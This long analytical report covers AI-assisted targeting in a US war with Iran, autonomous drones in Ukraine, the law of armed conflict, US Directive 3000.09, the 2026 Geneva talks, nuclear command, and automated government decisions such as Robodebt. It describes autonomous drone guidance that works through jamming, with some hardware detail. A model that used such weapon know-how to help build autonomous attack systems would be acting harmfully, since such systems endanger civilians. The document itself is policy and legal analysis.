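The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the Minab site. One person working twelve hours a day for four days would have had less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

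After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has found some anomalies, according to a person quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Comparing a database entry with recent images is a sensible task to delegate, since a false alarm only prompts another look. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

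### Defences that fire by themselves

Navies accepted automatic firing against missiles decades ago. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and shoot without a further command once the crew has set it to automatic. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, too little time for a person to confirm each shot.

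The war with Iran showed how many such decisions an army may face. Cooper said within the first 100 hours that Iran had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones, according to Israel National News. American Patriot and THAAD batteries, along with destroyers, intercepted hundreds of the missiles during the campaign. The published totals do not show how many of the interceptor launches a person approved.

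The main danger is to friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 showed. Fox News reports that the United States lost three F-15s to friendly fire in Kuwait within days of the war's start, but these losses alone do not show that an automatic system was at fault.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot by radio, and jamming tends to cut the link near the target. The pilot can get round this by marking the target while the picture is still good. Software then follows the target from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. Channel 24's Ukrainian report *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* quotes Major Danylo Polozhukhno of an unmanned systems regiment, whose drones lock on to targets and guide themselves over the last metres. He says his unit does not use drones that select targets without an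 operator.

The pilot still chooses the target but gives up the chance to change his mind. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the link fails at that distance and a child then walks up to the target, nobody can call off the attack.

Such a drone needs very little extra hardware to search for its own targets. Both versions need a camera and a small computer, and they differ mostly in software. United24 Media describes a modified Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, in which an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer guides the final approach without GPS. Investigators who find such a computer in wreckage know that the drone could process images, but they cannot tell from the hardware whether the drone or a person chose the target.

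### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told journalists that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which relays his account from *New Scientist*, a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. There they switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. The unit later sent piloted drones to look, which found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

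Nobody has published footage of the attack. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test. His company has an interest in showing that the technology works. On a busy front, something else could have killed the soldiers before the piloted drones arrived. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) rightly presents the story as a manufacturer's claim. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the deaths as fact and says they were probably the first of their kind.

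Even if the account is accurate, it is little evidence of how well the drones chose their targets. Only three hits are known from the ten drones, so up to seven attacks are unexplained, and nobody has said whether the software could recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. Kokhanovskyy claimed that everything found in the area would be dead. A weapon like that needs an area with only the enemy in it. He also said the test remained a one-off because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

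A possible earlier attack of this kind is no better documented. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have operated autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed that it had killed anyone.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left more physical evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian officers and specialists believe the drone picked its final target itself. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. The unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code that reportedly showed which kinds of object the system had learned to attack.

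The missing antennas prove little, because a drone can fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates without an antenna, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is much stronger evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' description of it. The reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that it made the computer in the reporters' photographs. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Russia has not acknowledged the strike. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the strike is the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

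According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone was heading for propane tanks, failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. The deaths therefore do not seem to have resulted from the software mistaking people for something else, and a piloted drone could have crashed in the same place. People had also decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, which endangered civilians whatever target the software then picked. However, nobody had the chance to see the people on video and turn the drone away, as a pilot might have done.

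### What drives the shift, and what slows it

The strongest military reason for letting drones choose their own targets is that jamming can cut them off from their operators. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." That argument is a good reason to prepare for autonomous attacks, but it justifies carrying them out only if autonomous drones work better than drones that people direct. Anthony King, a war researcher at the University of Exeter, told *New Scientist* that human control is still more effective.

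A shortage of people also gives armed forces a reason to automate. A pilot normally flies one drone at a time, so a unit with ten pilots can have ten drones in the air. If the drones need nobody after launch, the unit is limited only by how many it can buy and prepare, and a Jetson Orin computer costs only a few hundred dollars.

Speed and volume mattered most in Iran. Cooper said AI had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, and The Washington Institute cites his claim that the United States met its military objectives in less than forty days. By July he had reportedly told the Pentagon that his target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran kept attacking American forces into November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. Faster targeting helped the military get through the list sooner,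 but someone still had to judge whether striking everything on it would end the war.

Poor reliability has held armies back as much as principle has. A Ukrainian source told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. Ukraine's ban is another restraint, though Kokhanovskyy says officials are discussing with manufacturers whether to relax it. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, says Ukraine has been testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. In the United States, policy requires human judgement over the use of force, and a senior special operations officer has urged care that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

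Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned on 20 October 2026 that AI was on track to crowd out human decision-making in war. In Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), he says AI lets forces strike an unprecedented number of targets a day, and that opaque systems raise the risk of error and unintended escalation. Events in Iran support his claim about the number of targets well. Evidence that AI systems cause escalation still comes mostly from simulations and argument.

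In a joint statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now argue that the speed and scale of AI targeting may make it impossible to respect the rules that protect civilians, whatever the error rate. The table of review times gives this some support, but it also shows that an army can give reviewers more time for each target by adding reviewers or starting earlier. Central Command instead cut its civilian-harm team to one person.

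Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that after a strike nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or attacked, so an army could not learn from its mistakes and a court could not assign blame. He overstates this a little, since the unit near Bakhmut sent piloted drones to look and Ukrainian specialists read the code from a Russian computer. But the piloted drones could show only what lay on the ground afterwards, and the specialists could read the computer because its makers had not encrypted it.

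## What do the rules on weapons require people to decide?

The law of armed conflict applies to a drone that picks its own target, just as it does to a rifle. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so governments disagree about how much the general rules already require of people and whether to add to them.

### Which duties call for an evaluation?

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the duties described here, at least in substance, as binding customary law.

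The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Software can make many of these distinctions, because telling a launcher from a lorry is a prediction task. People are harder to classify. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A program would have to infer from a few seconds of video what someone is doing and intends to do. If there is doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to treat the person as a civilian.

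Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a program predicts two civilian deaths from a strike on a launcher that is about to fire at a city, and two from a strike on an empty supply lorry. The first strike may well be lawful, but the second almost certainly is not. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so deciding whether the deaths would be excessive still requires a judgement, even if the estimate is perfect.

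An attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Deciding what is feasible requires another evaluation. The duty to take these precautions can favour using machines, since a commander whose software spots civilians more reliably than her analysts do may break the rule by not using it. The duty to call off an attack counts against using a drone that has lost its link to the operator, although the law allows artillery shells, which nobody can recall after firing either.

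### Must a person make the evaluation?

The Protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some lawyers read this as requiring people to do the evaluating themselves, because a machine cannot answer to a court and has no view of its own about what is excessive. Anews reports that before the Geneva conference of November 2026, the UN human rights office also questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for these rules, warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot judge beforehand whether the harm will be excessive.

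Other lawyers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same words. They argue that because the duties fall on people, not on the weapon, a commander can meet hers by judging in advance that using this weapon in this place for this long will be lawful. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual takes this view. On this reading, she may rely on software as she relies on a fuse, if that is reasonable, and nobody has to approve each target.

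The disagreement depends heavily on what counts as one attack. An army might send ten drones to hunt for tanks over 20 square kilometres for six hours. If this is a single attack, one evaluation before launch covers every strike. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to make as many as ten evaluations, using facts that nobody has at launch. The Protocol defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary, which does not settle the question. But it forbids bombarding clearly separate targets in a town as if they were one, so a commander probably can't cover a whole city with one evaluation.

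The second reading fits the text better, since the Protocol does not mention approval of individual targets. But it allows less than it seems to. A commander who establishes at noon that a road is free of civilians knows much less about it by evening. The longer a weapon searches and the wider its area, the less her evaluation covers what the weapon will do. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water passes this test easily. Drones like those a Ukrainian unit reportedly tested near Bakhmut could pass it only where there are no civilians, and even there they would have to spare soldiers who surrender.

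### What the American directive requires

The United States has unusually detailed rules on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people often describe it in one of those ways. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the original 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-recognition experiments and the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

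The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks in general, or even all tanks of one model, do not.

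The same hardware can therefore be classed as either semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen tank will be in view when the missile starts searching. If they fire it into a valley to find whatever tanks are there, it counts as an autonomous weapon. The strike in Zaporizhzhia would be hard to classify, because lawyers could disagree about whether the selected target was the petrol station or the propane tanks.

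All of these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The requirement applies to the weapon's design, training and procedures, so a commander could exercise her judgement when she chooses the area, the time and the type of target. The sentence does not require anyone to look at the particular target before the weapon fires.

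### Who has to approve a weapon

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The table shows how the rules apply to some examples.

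| System | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle the pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at people | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank and destroys it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that proposes a list of targets | Probably not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |
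| Software that attacks computer networks | Cyberspace capability | Directive does not apply |

The gun in the second row is exempt because an operator supervises it, it fires only at objects, and it defends a crewed ship against an attack that is too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot. Similar exemptions cover the defence of bases and uncrewed vehicles, and the use of non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects. Automation is sensible in these cases but not safe, as the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 show. A Patriot battery that fired automatically at incoming missiles would probably be exempt today, so the senior officials might never see its faults.

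In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, and that it takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or request an operator's input. In the second review, officials look for evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A weapon that learns from the battlefield could therefore need frequent reviews, depending on how officials interpret "substantially".

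The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. So someone still has to decide how bad a mistaken strike is compared with a missed one.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The rule on human judgement, the general testing requirements and the duty to carry out a legal review would still apply, because they are in other parts of the directive. But a weapon fielded under a waiver would lack the only check that requires officials from outside the programme to agree.

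It is hard to tell how much the senior review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the department had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged proposals, an effect that a count of reviews would not show.

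### The 2026 dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum called NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but it was still unclear in December whether the Pentagon had met it, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

The meaning of "autonomous" had already mattered in a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented. According to Small Wars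 Journal (2026), NSPM-11 then called for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

"Any lawful use" permits a great deal because no American law bans autonomous weapons as such. The directive is a policy that the department can rewrite without Congress, so a company that relied on it to limit what "lawful" means could lose that limit. The directive also doesn't define "fully autonomous weapon", so the two sides could sign a contract containing that term and still disagree about which weapons it covers.

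Critics of the current definitions differ on how much to change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes updating them but keeping their basic structure. CSIS wants to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The case for this is clear from Iran, where software helped propose roughly 1,000 targets in a day. Such software seems to fall outside the directive because it fires nothing. But a definition that covers the whole chain could make officials review every map and database a targeting officer uses, and they might then review them all badly.

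Members of Congress have proposed narrower changes. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The provisions do not define human judgement, the vaguest part of the policy. The incident reports would probably achieve more, because they would let people outside the department count incidents.

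Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the revised directive would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and AI-generated targeting recommendations (Vincent, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these weapons, had its own staff for reducing civilian harm. This is a good question because the department had cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm to one person.

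Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to move faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on preparations for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told officials in September to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer who already has good test results, but it is not enough time to discover that the tests left out fog.

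### Britain, China and Russia

Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence said that year that this could mean supervising a weapon as it works or setting its limits beforehand. It also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

Semafor reported in June 2026 that British officials are considering lifting the requirement that people always choose targets, and that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. An operator who now picks each vehicle might then approve a type of vehicle and a stretch of road instead. The 2022 wording arguably allows this already, since setting limits beforehand counts as involvement. The change would still matter a great deal in practice, because nobody would look at the particular vehicle before the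 weapon destroyed it. Unscrupulous enemies and jamming may be reasons to own such weapons, but they are little help in deciding where using them would be lawful.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Among other things, the weapon must be impossible to stop once started and must be able to develop beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little, even though it sounds stricter than the American or British position. Russia maintains that existing law is enough and opposes a binding treaty.

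### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

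The experts agreed on those elements on 4 September 2026. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of a weapon and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack determines the specific target and the timing.

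According to the elements, states should use such weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the operation's target types, duration, area and scale, and make it possible to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". These provisions fit the view that a person may evaluate an attack in advance, provided that it is small enough to evaluate.

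The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general law because they could not agree on what to prohibit. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support among the experts, but the final text omits it.

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, called on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Most governments were willing to ask for negotiations, but the five opponents include some of the states most likely to use such weapons.

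The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November. The proposals before it differed on whether to write a treaty and how quickly to do so.

| | What to produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
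| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument, legal nature open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements while drafting a treaty instead of first discussing them all again. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count of supporting states halfway through the conference.

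The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Under the adopted text, the experts have until 2028 to agree by consensus on an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The experts will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing, and will recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. They meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027.

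This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself and not only its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", Anews reports. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and non-governmental organisations called it the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The critics have the better argument about what the text commits anyone to. Two more years of work could end without a protocol if a single state objects, and the parties could not even agree on an agenda for this conference.

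States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside this convention, perhaps through the General Assembly. Governments did something similar with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the convention had produced less than they wanted. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still discourage some buyers and manufacturers, but it would bind only the states that joined, and some of these would face neighbours that had not.

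### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rivals have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The following month, a defence act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

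Both texts leave out much of what leads up to a decision. The US nuclear review of 2022 had gone further and committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or executing the president's decision, but another administration can replace a review. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it, so the two largest nuclear powers seem unwilling to let others define the limits.

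A machine could strongly influence the decision even if a person makes it, as promised. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on any night is one in a million. Only about 1% of its alarms would be right. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raised the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 99%. Now suppose software merges the two and shows the president "99%", but both systems depend on the same faulty satellite. The true figure is still about 1%. The president has full control over the decision, but must make it within a few minutes and with a badly wrong estimate.

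In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, reported a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would start with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons would let a state replace him with software. It would also let a leader take advice from a language model, although in tests such models have changed their recommendation when the question was translated.

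### Could anyone check?

Governments can verify some limits on missiles by counting silos in satellite images. Verifying that a drone waits for its operator to decide is much harder. The camera and computer are the same either way, and the owner can change the software overnight, so an inspector who tested the drone would not know what it did later that week.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What could reveal a breach |
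|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Every party to a conflict | An investigation with access to the attacker's records |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department, which can rewrite it | Approval papers and test results |
| British policy | British forces, until ministers change it | Internal records, if Parliament obtains them |
| The experts' elements of 2026 | Nobody, as a treaty | Captured weapons with readable software |
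| Nuclear statements | The governments that made them, politically | Very little that an outsider could see |

The American directive is the easiest of these to check, at least for Americans with security clearance. It calls for officials to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, so Congress could ask for the documents and count the exemptions, approvals and waivers. Publishing only the totals would reveal little to an enemy. But the documents could not show whether an officer exercised "appropriate" judgement in a particular case. Investigators would need a log of what the officer saw and how long she had to decide.

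The bans that the ICRC wants might be easier to verify than a general duty of human judgement. If a state promised not to build weapons that search for people, investigators could look in captured drones for software trained to recognise people. Ukrainian specialists reportedly read the target list in a Russian drone this way. The method fails if the owner encrypts the drone's memory. It also misses drones that search only for trucks, even though attacking a truck usually endangers its driver.

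## What limits apply when public offices let machines decide?

Outside war, most limits on delegation come from administrative law, the rules by which courts check how officials use their powers. A statute usually gives a power to a named office-holder, such as a tax commissioner. If someone challenges a decision, a court may ask whether the office-holder or an authorised deputy really exercised the power, gave reasons where the law requires them, and considered the individual case. Legislators wrote most of these statutes with human officials in mind, so these questions are harder to answer when a program makes the decision.

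### Who made the decision?

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter saying the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. The official never read the letter. Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time, but in 2016 the office waived only a small part of the interest and wanted the rest.

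In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive the interest required somebody to reach a conclusion and an outward act to express it, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought an agency should not be able to disown something it had sent out in the form of a decision. He pointed out that government departments already made decisions in bulk without human thought. Huggins (2018) reports in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, and cites a count of 29 provisions in Australian federal law that expressly let computers decide on an official's behalf.

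The majority thought such cases would probably be rare, but any office that sends template letters by the thousand could produce another. Kerr has the better argument about fairness, because the tax office chose the template and Pintarich had no way of knowing what the official was thinking. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, also argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision". But if every official-looking output counts as a decision, a demand for money that nobody considered may bind the recipient until he challenges it. A law that names the computer as a decision-maker settles who decided, but the decision can still be wrong.

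The duty to consider individual cases still allows fixed rules. In the *British Oxygen* case of 1971, a British ministry had refused grants for any item costing less than £25, so British Oxygen got nothing for more than £4 million worth of gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the rule, as long as officials would listen to anyone with something new to say. A program could apply the £25 minimum, but a person would have to read the letter from a company with an unusual case.

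Public offices can find it harder to give reasons for a decision when they rely on software. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had violated their right to a fair procedure. The district used scores from a private company's software when deciding whether to dismiss teachers, and the company kept the calculation secret. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores, so an official who cited a score as the reason for a dismissal could not have shown that it was right.

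One way to avoid these problems is to let machines decide only where an official would have no choice to make. Since 2017 German law has allowed fully automatic administrative decisions if legislation permits them and the case leaves no room for discretion or evaluation. New Zealand's parliament passed a law in May 2026 that widens automated decisions on welfare. The government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) promises to use them only where decisions are straightforward and need no discretion, and expects fewer errors, fewer unnecessary debts and more time for case managers to see clients. These benefits are plausible, since having a clerk retype figures helps nobody. But a calculation that needs no discretion can still depend on facts that took judgement to establish. Before a program can subtract a claimant's income from her benefit, for example, somebody has to work out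 whether the money she received from her brother was a gift or a loan.

The United States has a related idea, the "inherently governmental function". Federal law defines this as a function "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must perform it. Examples in the procurement rules include commanding troops, prosecuting crimes and setting an agency's policy. The rules are meant to limit contractors, who may gather information and suggest options but may not take over the decision.

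The definition does not mention software, but a job that is too important for a contractor's employee also seems too important for a contractor's program, especially when the company's engineers decide how the program weighs each factor. An agency that builds and runs its own program, however, could argue that its employees are performing the function with a tool. The definition therefore helps identify which decisions an agency must control, but not how much of the work a machine may do.

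### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits from people who had reported too little income. Before it began, the welfare department compared its records with the tax office's and reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department left most of the work to software, and it sent 20,000 notices a week once the online system was fully running in late 2016.

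The scheme's software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often as a total for a whole year, and asked the person to explain any discrepancy online. If she did not reply, or confirmed the figure, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then calculated the benefit she should have received in each fortnight at that income, and the department demanded that she repay the difference.

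Social security law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit only in the second half. In an invented example with the same pattern, the benefit is A$450 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400.

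| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$450 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not applicable | A$150 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$300 |

The averaged income is A$600 above the limit, so the benefit falls by A$300 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$3,900, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to A$4,290, even though the student reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

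The averaging would have been harmless if people on benefits earned steady incomes, but hardly any did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the later inquiry. In a summary on Austaxpolicy, he reports that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income across the year. Governments had spent decades changing the rules to encourage claimants to take casual work, which made steady incomes less likely.

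The burden of proof made the errors much worse. People had to document their earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), a reprint of the official inquiry's preface and overview, cites department figures showing that by January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that the software would average the incomes of most of the rest.

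The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, put the number of people affected at half a million, a figure that may include people who never paid. Some recipients fell into despair, and newspapers reported a young man's suicide soon after the full launch.

### How Robodebt survived for four years

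Lawyers in the social services department, which was responsible for policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income as before. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

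Every outside check then failed for a different reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave him a misleading explanation of the 2014 advice, and he concluded that the system was lawful. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never asked them to finish it. The department stopped raising debts on averages alone only in November 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser told it that averages were not enough. By then, Amato's case was about to succeed.

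The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues preparing the cabinet submission and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

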